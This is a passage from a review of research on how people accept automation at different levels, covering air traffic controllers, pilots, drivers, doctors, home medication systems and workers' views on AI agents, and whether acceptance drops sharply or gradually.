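Levels of automation are ranks, and nobody knows whether the step from level 6 to level 7 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. This alone can create a false tipping point. Suppose acceptance follows the gradual curve with a spread of 1.5, but the survey describes only four tools, at levels 3, 4, 9 and 10. The results will be 91%, 84%, 16% and 9%, which look like a sudden drop because the survey left out the levels where most of the decline happened.

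A study that tests only two levels of automation cannot show whether acceptance falls suddenly or gradually. Three levels allow a comparison between two drops, but the larger drop may reflect a larger change in the tool. Testing intermediate versions of the tool would help, as it would with the wording problem in Bekier's studies, provided that each version differs from the next in only one feature. If acceptance still drops at a single point, the feature that changes there is the likely cause.

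The researcher should compare a smooth curve with one that allows a sudden drop, and check which better predicts the answers of people whose data were not used to fit either curve. This takes a fairly large sample. If 100 different people judge each level, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points for each acceptance rate and up to about 12 points for the difference between two successive drops. One drop may therefore have to exceed the other by about 24 points before the researcher can be confident that it is steeper. A drop of 68 points after one of 15 would easily exceed that margin, but a drop of 30 points after one of 15 might not be enough.

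Asking the same people about every level would reduce this error and reveal each person's own limit. But it would also make the study's purpose easy to guess, and some respondents might report a neat cut-off because they think they should have one. Researchers could give half the sample the levels in random order to see whether the cut-off still appears.

Averages can mislead even in a large sample. In the pasteurisation experiment, where people used automation for a whole trial or not at all, an average reliance of 50% would describe almost nobody. A middling survey average could likewise come from one group with moderate views or two groups with opposite views. Publishing the distribution of individual limits would show which is the case.

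### Whether the levels form a scale

All of this assumes that the levels form a meaningful order, which some researchers dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that after 65 years the levels still fail to predict how people perform in complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues had participants who were not students, and to these four Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators. As the level of automation rose, routine performance improved in one of the five studies, worsened in another and showed no trend in the other three.

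These results concern performance rather than acceptance, so they do not show that the level of automation is a poor predictor of refusal. Another of their examples is more relevant to acceptance. Several airlines had ranked their cockpit automation in strict levels but, according to an aviation working group, found that this assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, in many combinations. If these combinations cannot be ranked, a pilot cannot name the highest level she would accept.

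David Kaber, whose article opened this debate in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, acknowledges that individual experiments have given conflicting results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still defends levels of automation because they are handy and designers have no adequate replacement. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber calls for more detailed descriptions of the levels, covering how people respond to each one, including their workload and awareness of the situation, in normal and abnormal conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that finer distinctions will help if the concept itself is faulty.

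Other contributors were also divided. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes Sheridan, who helped devise the original scale, as writing that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber, Wickens wanted these changes partly to account for discontinuities in how people respond to different levels of automation. A tipping point in acceptance would be one such discontinuity.

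The dispute continued over the "lumberjack effect", the prediction that more automation improves performance while it works and worsens performance when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and reported no such trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the prediction properly.

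The tipping-point claim doesn't require a universal scale of automation, only an order among versions of the same tool. For example, versions of the conflict aid might suggest a turn, wait for approval, allow a veto or act alone. Comparing level 6 in a control room with level 6 in a cockpit or a smart home is much harder to justify.

Another objection is that a single scale combines automation with human control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a review that still uses the ten levels, reports Ben Shneiderman's criticism that such scales assume more automation must mean less human involvement. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a separate dimension for each. A conflict aid that sends every instruction itself, but lets the controller change or cancel any of them before it takes effect, would rate high on both. On the ten-level scale, the step from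 level 6 to level 7 both gives the tool more independence and removes the controller's veto. An experiment that varied automation and control separately could show whether people object to how much the tool does or to losing the power to stop it.

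## How acceptance varies with automation level in other fields

You and Zhou (2026) come close to that experiment in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, which tested three versions of a home medication system that recognises a medicine container and records that the user has taken a dose. In the first, the user starts the recognition and confirms the result before the system records it. In the second, the user still starts the recognition, but the system records the dose without asking and offers an undo button. The third is fully automatic, so the system starts the recognition and records the dose itself, with no routine undo.

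Participants handled containers that were empty or held placebos in three scripted scenes: a dose on time, a late dose, and a mix-up with the wrong medicine. Thirty-two people tried all three versions, but only 27 sets of answers were complete enough to use for the main rating scales.

| Measure (scales run from 1 to 5) | User confirms first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
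| Confidence and comfort (27 people) | 3.78 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Trust and reliance (27) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control (27) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance (32) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction (32) | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| People who ranked it first (32) | 12 | 17 | 3 |

The undo version did best on most measures, but You and Zhou found no significant difference between undo and confirmation in satisfaction or ranking. Both did significantly better than the fully automatic version on satisfaction, safety and ranking. Acceptance seems to hold roughly steady from confirmation to undo and then drop at full automation, rather than peak at undo.

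The drop also came at a higher level of automation than the controllers' tipping point. On the ten-level scale, a tool that waits for approval is at level 5, and one that acts first and then informs the user is at level 7. Participants were about as satisfied with level 7 as with level 5, as long as they could reverse what the system had done. Reversal is easier in a medication record, where a wrong entry can be corrected, than in air traffic control, where nobody can undo a turn that an aircraft has already flown.

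The missing undo button may not account for the whole drop, because the fully automatic version also started the recognition for the user. The autonomy and control score is also hard to interpret because one item on the scale was "I can undo or override system actions easily". A participant who gave the fully automatic version a low mark on that item was describing it correctly, whether or not she minded. The satisfaction score does not have this problem, and it fell by more (1.09 points, against 0.87 for autonomy and control).

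You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults. Five preferred the fully automatic version. They mentioned poor memory, weak eyesight, trembling hands and small buttons, and found requests to confirm an extra chore. Three preferred to confirm every entry, mostly because they worried about where their data went, and the other three preferred undo. The averages in the table don't show this division, and a designer who followed them would remove the version that some of the frailest users liked best.

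### Doctors and their paperwork

Doctors' ratings of safety decline more steadily as automation increases. In *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI*, Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and Berkovsky (2025) gave 38 Australian general practitioners a mock-up of a patient-record system with generative AI. The doctors used it with invented patients for three tasks: extracting information from a specialist's letter, summarising records, and turning a recorded consultation into notes. Each task had versions with low, medium and high levels of automation.

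In the extraction task, the low version highlighted possible diagnoses and drugs, and the doctor selected them one at a time. The medium version presented a complete list for the doctor to choose from. The high version selected everything in advance and let the doctor remove items before confirming.

Perceived safety fell significantly with each step up in automation in all three tasks. More than 70% of the doctors rated low automation as safe or safe with caution, while 30 to 35% called high automation probably or definitely unsafe. In the extraction and consultation tasks, even high automation still required the doctor's confirmation. Perceived safety was therefore already falling while the doctor still made the decision, which fits a gradual decline better than a sudden drop at the point where the tool takes over.

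Medium automation was the most popular choice for every task, with 42% for extraction, 32% for summaries and 31% for consultation notes. This is compatible with the steady fall in perceived safety as automation increased. Moving from low to medium automation may save a doctor a lot of clicking for a little extra risk, while the next step up may save much less for about the same extra risk. She would then prefer medium automation, even though she thinks each level is less safe than the one below.

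The evidence that doctors prefer medium automation is not very strong. In two of the tasks, more than two-thirds of them chose something else. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also report answers to a question with different options. In those answers, 53%, 45% and 32% wanted the three tasks "more automated", and another 16 to 21% wanted them completely automated. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general preference for medium automation. The finding about safety is stronger, because every doctor rated every level.

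### Drivers' favourite levels

The car industry has its own scale of automation, from level 0 to level 5. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a yearly national survey, with 1,992 respondents in 2025. After watching a video that explained the levels, respondents said which one they would be most comfortable with if they could own any such car within a couple of years and cost were no barrier. Levels 2 and 3 were the most popular every year, with 20 to 26% of drivers choosing level 2 and 23 to 24% choosing level 3.

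The foundation gives a full breakdown for 316 drivers who answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. The table shows their first answers, and its last column is the running total of the shares, starting from the top row.

| Level | What the car does | Favourite level | This level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | 10.4% | 100% |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | 9.5% | 90% |
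| 2 | Steers and controls speed, with the driver in control throughout | 24.1% | 80% |
| 3 | Drives, but the driver must take over when asked | 22.2% | 56% |
| 4 | Drives itself in some conditions, and the driver need not pay attention | 18.4% | 34% |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere at any time | 15.5% | 16% |

The third column peaks in the middle and the fourth declines steadily, although both come from the same answers. If every driver named the highest level she would accept, the share naming level L would be

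A(L) − A(L + 1)

where A(L) is the share who accept level L. A cluster of favourites in the middle is then what a smooth decline in acceptance looks like when a survey asks people to pick one level. From level 1 upwards, the logistic curve for personal limits fits the last column to within about two percentage points, with a mean limit of 3.3 and a spread s of about 1.0. At its steepest, it falls by about 25 points per level.

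Treating a driver's favourite level as the highest they would accept is a strong assumption. A driver most comfortable at level 2 might still accept level 4, in which case acceptance at the higher levels is greater than the table shows. But these figures show no sign of a tipping point. Acceptance falls by 24 points at level 3, where the car takes over the driving, then by 22 at level 4 and 18 at level 5.

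When the same 316 drivers answered again about five years later, many had moved towards the middle. Of those who had first chosen level 5, 57% now chose a lower level, and 49% of those who had first chosen level 0 now chose a higher one. Some of this would happen even if nobody's opinion had changed, because a person at the end of a scale whose answer varies can only move inwards. But random changes should move about as many people up as down, and the foundation's figures imply that about 35% of the drivers moved down and 23% moved up. Enthusiasm for the higher levels therefore probably fell somewhat, at least among these drivers, who do not necessarily represent the country.

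The yearly surveys show a similar divergence between 2019 and 2025, with trust that the technology would reduce crashes rising for level 2 and falling for levels 4 and 5. In 2025, 47.2% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at level 2, and 80.6% at level 5. The gap may be partly due to familiarity, since drivers can buy level 2 systems but most know level 5 only from its description and from news reports about robotaxis.

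Acceptance also varies widely at the same level of automation. Over the period, drivers became more comfortable with full automation in trains and subways and less comfortable with it in every kind of road vehicle the survey covered. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 54% of the 2,898 American vehicle owners surveyed had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, and 31% had high trust in one to transport children. The level of automation is the same for both errands, so if each driver has a limit on how much automation they accept, it depends on the errand.

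### Pilots and the empty seat

Pilots' answers about smaller crews are much more negative. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, surveyed 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots about two proposals. In the milder proposal, one of the two pilots leaves the cockpit to rest during cruise and returns for the approach and landing. In the other, a single pilot operates the whole flight. Both would rely on more automation and on support from the ground.

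On a five-point scale, acceptance averaged 2.12 for the resting-pilot proposal and 1.59 for the single-pilot proposal. About 81% of respondents rejected reduced crews overall. The difference between the proposals was large relative to how much the pilots' answers varied, but both averages were below the middle of the scale. If there is a tipping point, it probably lies between today's two-pilot cockpit, which the survey did not ask respondents to rate, and the resting-pilot proposal.

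This break would differ from the controllers'. In both proposals a pilot still flies the aircraft and can still make the decisions, but has no colleague to check them for some or all of the flight. In their written answers, the pilots emphasised emergencies, workload and cross-checking, and many said that automation was useful support but could not replace a second pilot. They objected to losing a safeguard at least as much as to giving a machine too much authority.

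Trust in automation correlated with acceptance at 0.32, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variance. That is somewhat more than all the predictors together explained in Bekier's first survey of controllers. Older pilots were slightly less accepting (a correlation of −0.21). Worry about losing one's job had no significant relationship with acceptance, which is some evidence against the suspicion that pilots make safety arguments out of self-interest. However, the job-insecurity scale was only moderately reliable, so the study may have missed a weak relationship.

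### How much involvement workers want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison across occupations. It defines an AI agent as a program that plans and carries out tasks with software tools but takes no physical action. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks.

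Shao and colleagues devised a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H2 it needs minimal human input, at H3 the two are equal partners, at H4 the agent cannot succeed without human input, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Workers most often chose H3 in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation whose workers most often chose H5.

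Workers chose a higher level of human agency than experts considered necessary in 47.5% of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers chose a lower level than experts did in the remaining tasks, about a quarter of the total. Shao and colleagues suggest that these differences could cause friction as agents improve.

Some of the gap may be a disagreement about facts. Workers and experts rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A credit analyst who answers "considerable" may want to stay involved, or may believe that the agent will make mistakes without her. The experts, who knew the agents better, could disagree with her on that point even if neither side had a preference about who does the work. The ratings are also from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the experts would probably put the necessary involvement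 lower today.

In a separate question, the survey asked workers how much they would want an AI system to do a task if it could do it completely. The average answer was positive for 46.1% of tasks, even though the survey had first asked workers to consider job security and how much they enjoyed the work. Only about 7% of tasks had an average rating of 4 or more out of 5, and about 6% had an average of 2 or less.

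Workers most often wanted automation to free time for more valuable work, a reason they gave in 69% of the favourable or neutral ratings. They were less keen to automate tasks that they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or whose automation could put their jobs at risk (−0.22). In arts, design and media, the average rating was positive for only 17.1% of tasks. These results support the suggestion from the controller interviews that people would rather give up dull tasks than interesting ones. But both correlations are weak, and as in the controller surveys, most of the variation comes from other factors.

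### Objections to performance and objections of principle

The controller surveys left open whether people refuse a tool because it makes decisions or because they expect it to make bad ones. *Performance or Principle* (2025), by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, reports a survey that helps to separate the two reasons. It asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a set of seminar slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), describes the method. Each person rated ten randomly chosen occupations, so about 25 people rated each one. For each occupation, respondents said whether AI should assist with its core tasks and whether AI should fully automate them. They answered first for AI with its current abilities, and then for an imagined AI that outperforms humans at a much lower cost.

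*People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (SUFE, 2026), a Shanghai university's copy of a Harvard article, reports that support for AI as an aid was 94% for current AI and nearly 96% for an imagined AI that was better and cheaper. A majority of raters favoured full automation in 30% of occupations with current AI and in 58% with the imagined AI.

Friis and Riley distinguish two kinds of objection. Performance objections concern accuracy, reliability, speed or cost, and should fade as the technology improves. Objections of principle are that using AI for a job is wrong however well it performs. The survey measured these with a seven-item moral repugnance scale that ran from 1 to 7. One item listed by Downes and colleagues is about feeling betrayed on discovering that the job involves AI. An occupation counted as repugnant to automate if its average score was above the midpoint of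 4 after allowing for sampling error.

About 12% of occupations met that standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives scores of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 5.64 for marriage and family therapists. File clerks had the lowest score listed, at 2.17. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes jobs where only one of the two kinds of objection applies. AI may soon be able to do much of a school psychologist's or fraud examiner's work and still meet moral resistance. The public would already accept more automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' work than AI can currently deliver.

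When only the description of the AI changed, and not the level of automation, the number of occupations with majority support for replacement nearly doubled. The description made little difference to support for AI as an aid, although that could hardly have risen much above 94%. One would expect this pattern if people worry most about errors when nobody is there to catch them. Much of the resistance to highly automated tools therefore seems to come from people expecting the tools to be worse than a human.

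Even when raters were asked to assume that AI was better and cheaper, nearly 42% of occupations had no majority in favour of automation. If these include all of the 12% that people found repugnant to automate, roughly 30% of occupations fit neither of Friis and Riley's clear cases. For these occupations, better performance did not win a majority, but raters did not clearly think automation was wrong. Some of those raters may have doubted the premise. It is hard to imagine an AI that outperforms a nuclear reactor operator, for example, and respondents who couldn't may have answered about the AI they knew.

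The headline figures also make opinion look more changeable than it was. An occupation counts as supported once more than half its raters agree, so a rise from 45% to 55% is enough to change its classification. Suppose that support varied across occupations along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a made-up but reasonable figure. An 11-point increase in average support would then raise the share of occupations with a majority from 30% to 58%. Subtracting 30% from 94% wouldn't measure a drop in acceptance either, because SUFE's article describes the 94% as a share of respondents, while the 30% is a share of occupations. The survey also has no level of automation between an aid and a full replacement, so it can't locate a tipping point.

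Friis and Riley asked about whole occupations, but people may draw moral lines within a job. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of generative AI. One academic would let it produce the key points for a lecture but not the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use it for infographics but not for pictures of products on sale, since customers need to trust those. The academic's rule resembles a tipping point because more of the same help becomes unacceptable at a certain stage. The marketer's rule depends on what the picture is for and has little to do with how much of the work the AI does.

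### When people want both more automation and more control

All these studies, apart from the medication experiment, treat human involvement as whatever the machine does not do. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked about automation and human involvement separately. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, using 45 scenarios from nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person judged one scenario from each area, which gave 2,601 answers.

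The main question was how much of a task respondents would want an AI agent to do if it could do all of it. "None" received 16.0% of answers, "a little" 17.7%, "a moderate amount" 25.6%, "a lot" 25.8% and "the entire amount" 15.0%. So 84% wanted at least a little automation, 66% at least a moderate amount, 41% at least a lot, and 15% all of it. As with the drivers, acceptance fell at each level, with no single drop standing out. Answers varied considerably by area of life, with respondents rejecting all automation in 32% of the mental-health scenarios and 10% of the travel ones.

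Respondents also rated how much they would need to collaborate with the AI on the task. These ratings were practically unrelated to how much automation they wanted, once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors they had measured. If tasks fell on a single scale from human work to machine work, people who saw a need for more collaboration should have wanted less automation. The result therefore casts doubt on any reading of Shao and colleagues' scale that treats a request for human involvement as a request for less automation. It does not prove that collaboration and automation are independent in every sense, because one of the factors controlled for was how far respondents wanted the AI to take the lead, which probably overlaps with collaboration.

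Wheeler and colleagues propose four separate aspects of delegation: how much of the work the AI does, how closely the person stays involved, who directs the activity, and who has the final say. Someone planning a holiday could let an agent do all the searching and booking, but talk to it throughout, choose the destination herself, and approve each payment. No single level of automation describes this arrangement, because automation is high for the work itself and low for the final say.

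The respondents' own words partly support this. Of 2,156 usable descriptions of how the AI should do a task, 66% included a request for help or guidance, 48% a request that it do the work itself, and about a quarter both. One person wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference bounded autonomy and feature it prominently in their conclusions, yet only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, approve or override. Other respondents may have taken that right for granted. The survey had no rating question about the final say, so it can't show how many people would insist on it.

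### How far hypothetical answers can go

The doctors and the medication participants tried out prototypes with nothing at stake, and nearly everyone else was answering about descriptions. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a study of level 3 cars in 17 countries, includes the warning that acceptance may change substantially once people have driven such cars. Riley suspects that the public will become less comfortable with automated jobs "when it actually starts happening", because there will be more at stake. (His survey did not ask people about their own occupations.)

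The direction of the error is uncertain. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more of it automated, by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. But enthusiasts are more likely to try AI, and in Bekier and Molesworth's experiment, a first exercise with automation had the opposite effect.

If hypothetical questions lower acceptance, they probably lower it most at the high levels of automation, because the low levels are usually familiar. Many drivers have used a car that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but no airline pilot has flown a scheduled passenger jet designed for a single pilot. Unfamiliarity could therefore produce a decline in acceptance at the top levels, or even a break, that would shrink with use. Information alone may not remove it. JD Power found that the share of consumers who could correctly identify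 full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, while its index of confidence in self-driving cars stayed at 39 out of 100.

Acceptance does not drop at the same kind of step in different fields, as a general threshold would require. The pilots rejected proposals that left a human in command, while the medication participants were content with a system that acted without asking. Among the drivers, preference fell by similar amounts at each step from level 2 upwards. Acceptance also differed widely between tasks at the same level, which is also evidence against a single cut-off.

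A looser generalisation has better support, that people accept more automation when they can still correct it. The medication study is the most direct evidence, but it is small. Its participants could undo an entry in a record, which gave them much less control than a veto over an action with physical consequences would. The next section covers experiments on perceived autonomy, which test more directly whether people object to automation because they lose control.

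## Why people resist tools that take over decisions

A controller could have several reasons to dislike a conflict aid that sends its own instructions. She may want to make the decisions herself, or no longer feel that she is the one keeping the aircraft apart. She may think the aid picks poor solutions, or expect to be blamed for what it does. These reasons call for different remedies, and not all of them imply a sharp drop in acceptance at the point where the tool takes over.

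### Autonomy and competence

Michèle Rieth and other researchers used interviews, workshops and a survey to study how automation affects controllers. They concluded that controllers need to feel competent, to have control over decisions, and to feel connected to the people they work with. As Aviation Today reported, Rieth told a Eurocontrol webinar that people are more likely to lose their sense of autonomy and competence when automation crosses "a critical boundary from information automation to decision automation". This boundary comes at a lower level of automation than the tipping point in Bekier's survey, because an aid that only proposes a turn has already crossed it.

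In *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design*, Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) tested whether letting people choose the level of automation would prevent this loss. They ran the same online experiment with 93 novices and with 126 air traffic controllers, who all handled two tasks at once. Some participants had only information automation, some had only decision automation, and the rest could switch between the two.

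The results were similar in both groups. Being able to switch could raise participants' perceived autonomy, and it led to high satisfaction and a better view of their own role, even though they rarely switched. People who never switch do the same work as those with the fixed version of the same tool, so any gain in perceived autonomy must come from knowing that they can switch.

Rieth and colleagues measured autonomy and satisfaction, not willingness to have the tool at work. A short online task also can't show whether the benefit lasts. A controller might stop caring about an option she never uses, or value it more after the first time she needs it.

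*Give Me a Choice* (2024), a paper on AI support and perceived autonomy, cites evidence from other kinds of work. In an experiment on assembly-line training, trainees reported less autonomy and motivation when the system chose the best option for them than when they helped choose. In another study, loan officers had only to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants the decision. They began manipulating the data to regain influence over the decisions.

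In adaptive automation, the system rather than the person controls when the level of automation changes. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, built an adaptive conflict aid at Delft University of Technology. The aid normally only warned of conflicts, but it also counted "self-complicating" decisions, in which a participant solved one conflict by creating another. After one, two or three of these, depending on the condition, it proposed solutions for the next 30 seconds. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal before the aid carried it out, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

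Eighteen students and staff took part, none of them professional controllers, and the researchers analysed data from 16. The aid made the simulated traffic safer. When it stepped in after a single decision that complicated the participant's own task, participants had significantly fewer conflict alerts than in any other condition. The more readily it stepped in, the more frustration participants reported and the less acceptable they rated it, but both changes were small and not statistically significant. Participants still accepted about 85% of its proposals.

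This is weak evidence that people object to a system choosing when to help. No participant could choose the level, so the experiment cannot separate that objection from others. The participants' comments suggest a different objection, that the aid interfered with their plans. One said, "Sometimes I had another plan in my head". Participants often put two aircraft on conflicting paths on purpose because they meant to turn one again soon after. The aid had no information about these intentions and treated the manoeuvre as a mistake.

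When the automation ran alone, it created three new conflicts while solving the nine in the scenario. Participants using the aid at its most active setting created about eight, most of which IJtsma and colleagues attribute to participants rejecting its proposals. Some of the eight were probably deliberate and temporary rather than errors. However, the only time two aircraft came closer together than permitted was after a participant had rejected a proposal.

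*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of explanations in automated vehicles, cites work by de Visser and Parasuraman in which automation that adapted to both the situation and the user's preferences increased trust. The Delft aid responded to participants' errors but not to their preferences, which may explain why it did less well.

IJtsma and colleagues suggest letting the controller decide the level of support, or limiting the tool to providing better information. The first option, the adaptable approach, depends on people knowing when they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research in which people were overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload, and a report that the adaptable approach improved overall performance only to a limited extent. An overloaded controller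 may be too busy to notice that she should hand over some of the work.

### The sense of causing the outcome

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews how automation affects this experience and divides it into the sense of intending an action, starting it, and controlling it as it unfolds. An air traffic controller who approves a turn proposed by an automated aid still starts the action, although she didn't come up with it. If the aid sends the turn without asking her, she also loses the sense of starting it.

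The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them about it. In one flight-simulator experiment that Pagliari and colleagues describe, participants flew with different degrees of autopilot assistance and rated how far they had caused the manoeuvre that avoided a conflict. Their ratings fell as the level of automation rose, but this is hard to interpret because they had in fact caused less of the manoeuvre. A low rating may be an accurate description rather than a complaint, as with the item about undoing actions in the medication study.

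Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge the same interval between a movement, such as a key press, and its effect, such as a tone, as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. Researchers treat a shorter judged interval as a sign of agency, although simply believing that one event caused the other may also shorten it.

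Automation does not always weaken people's sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which participants moved a dot while a computer program discarded their incorrect commands. When a delay made the game very difficult, participants felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command, presumably because the dot went where they wanted. A conflict aid that reliably did what the controller intended might likewise preserve her sense of agency at a fairly high level of automation.

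In another experiment, participants had the strongest sense of agency when they could choose among the most options, a weaker one with a medium number, and the weakest with only one. Levels 2 to 4 of the ten-level scale similarly reduce the options from a complete list to a few and then to a single suggestion. If sense of agency determines acceptance, acceptance should already be falling at these levels, even though the person still makes the decision.

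It is less certain that an operator's sense of agency determines whether they accept a system. Pagliari and colleagues cite one study in which a weaker sense of agency directly reduced a system's acceptability. They hypothesize that explaining a system's decisions would strengthen the operator's sense of agency and thereby make the system more acceptable.

Pagliari and colleagues also point out that a feeling of control can be an illusion. Designers could use this illusion to keep operators engaged, or to make a tool more acceptable, without giving operators any real influence. They acknowledge that this is an ethical problem. It is also a practical one, because a controller who wrongly believes she can stop an instruction may discover her mistake only when she needs to stop one.

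### Disagreement over method

An air traffic controller may be willing to let a tool decide and still reject it because it resolves conflicts between aircraft differently than she would. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a tool solves a problem the way its user would. The idea comes from MUFASA, a European research project on air traffic automation, and Westin developed it in the thesis described earlier.

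Conformance is difficult to test because no algorithm is certain to solve a conflict as a particular person would. Westin and the other MUFASA researchers therefore used recordings of human solutions instead of an algorithm. In the first week of the experiment, 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland solved conflicts by hand in a series of two-minute scenarios. In the fourth week they worked through the same traffic with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable ones. The researchers had rotated the airspace and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

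Controllers accepted more of their own solutions than of a colleague's, and they responded to their own faster, in 4.9 seconds on average against 5.9. Traffic complexity had almost the same effect on acceptance as conformance did: controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in complex traffic and 57.0% in simple traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, some of the acceptance in this experiment reflects a lack of time more than agreement.

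Controllers often rejected disguised replays of their own decisions, which was the most surprising result. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, reports 61 rejections out of 256 replays, or 23.8%. Westin's thesis gives 64, or 25%, which better fits its total of 337 acceptances out of 512 proposals. On either count, a tool that perfectly imitated a controller's past decisions would still be rejected about one time in four.

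The same experiment compared two levels of automation: at level 5 the aid acted only if the controller approved within 15 seconds, and at level 6 it acted after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected the proposal. Acceptance did not differ detectably between the two. But controllers usually answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the time run out, so the two conditions were nearly identical in practice. Westin acknowledges this and combined them for the analysis. The experiment therefore can't show whether acceptance falls between levels 5 and 6, and it did not include level 7, where the controller would lose the veto.

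#### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in further simulations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. They considered a bias against automated advice, a display that did not make the advice clear enough, and inconsistency in the controllers' own decisions.

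In a test for bias, five experienced controllers were told in one session that the proposals came from another controller, and in the other that they came from automation. The controllers rejected only one of 20 proposals, so acceptance could not vary much with the supposed source. On a questionnaire, they rated the solutions attributed to a human as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Two controllers reported accepting proposals they disagreed with. Controllers can therefore accept 95% of proposals while still preferring human advice and silently disagreeing with some of what they accept.

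The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed only the headings that were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and a more detailed one showed the safe combinations of heading and speed. Trainees found the detailed display easier to understand and preferred it, but it made no difference to how many proposals they accepted. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. The difference was in the same direction as in the first experiment, but a gap of two proposals could easily be chance.

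These results cast doubt on the idea that explanations will make tools acceptable, but they are not conclusive. The detailed display gave a better picture of the traffic, but it did not explain why the aid chose one solution over another. Pagliari and colleagues also expect explanations to work through the sense of agency, which Westin and colleagues did not measure.

Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three reasons. All 14 controllers had solved the same conflict four times, and whether they counted as consistent depended on how the researchers described the solutions. Eleven always made the same basic choice between turning one aircraft behind the other and turning it in front, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin's thesis reports that controllers also varied in the exact heading they gave.

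A rough calculation suggests that inconsistency could explain much of the 25%, though probably not all of it. Suppose a controller uses one solution three times out of four and another the rest of the time. A randomly chosen replay will differ from what she would do now in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, of cases. If she rejects those replays as often as the Irish controllers rejected a colleague's solutions (about 43%), she will turn down about 16% of her own past solutions because of inconsistency alone.

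Westin and colleagues suggest introducing a tool that matches each controller's style and letting it depart from that style as trust grows. They recognise that such a tool may reproduce the controller's errors, and that a colleague who takes over the sector may not understand what it has been doing. The thesis adds an ethical concern, that matching a controller's style can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well the tool performs. The safety problem might then shift from disuse of a good tool to misuse of a mediocre one.

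### Responsibility without control

If a tool issues instructions that an air traffic controller can't stop but must answer for, refusing it may be sensible however she feels about autonomy. Today's tools don't suggest what to do, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, so controllers have both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result. A tool at level 7 would take over the authority but leave them with the responsibility, unless the rules also changed.

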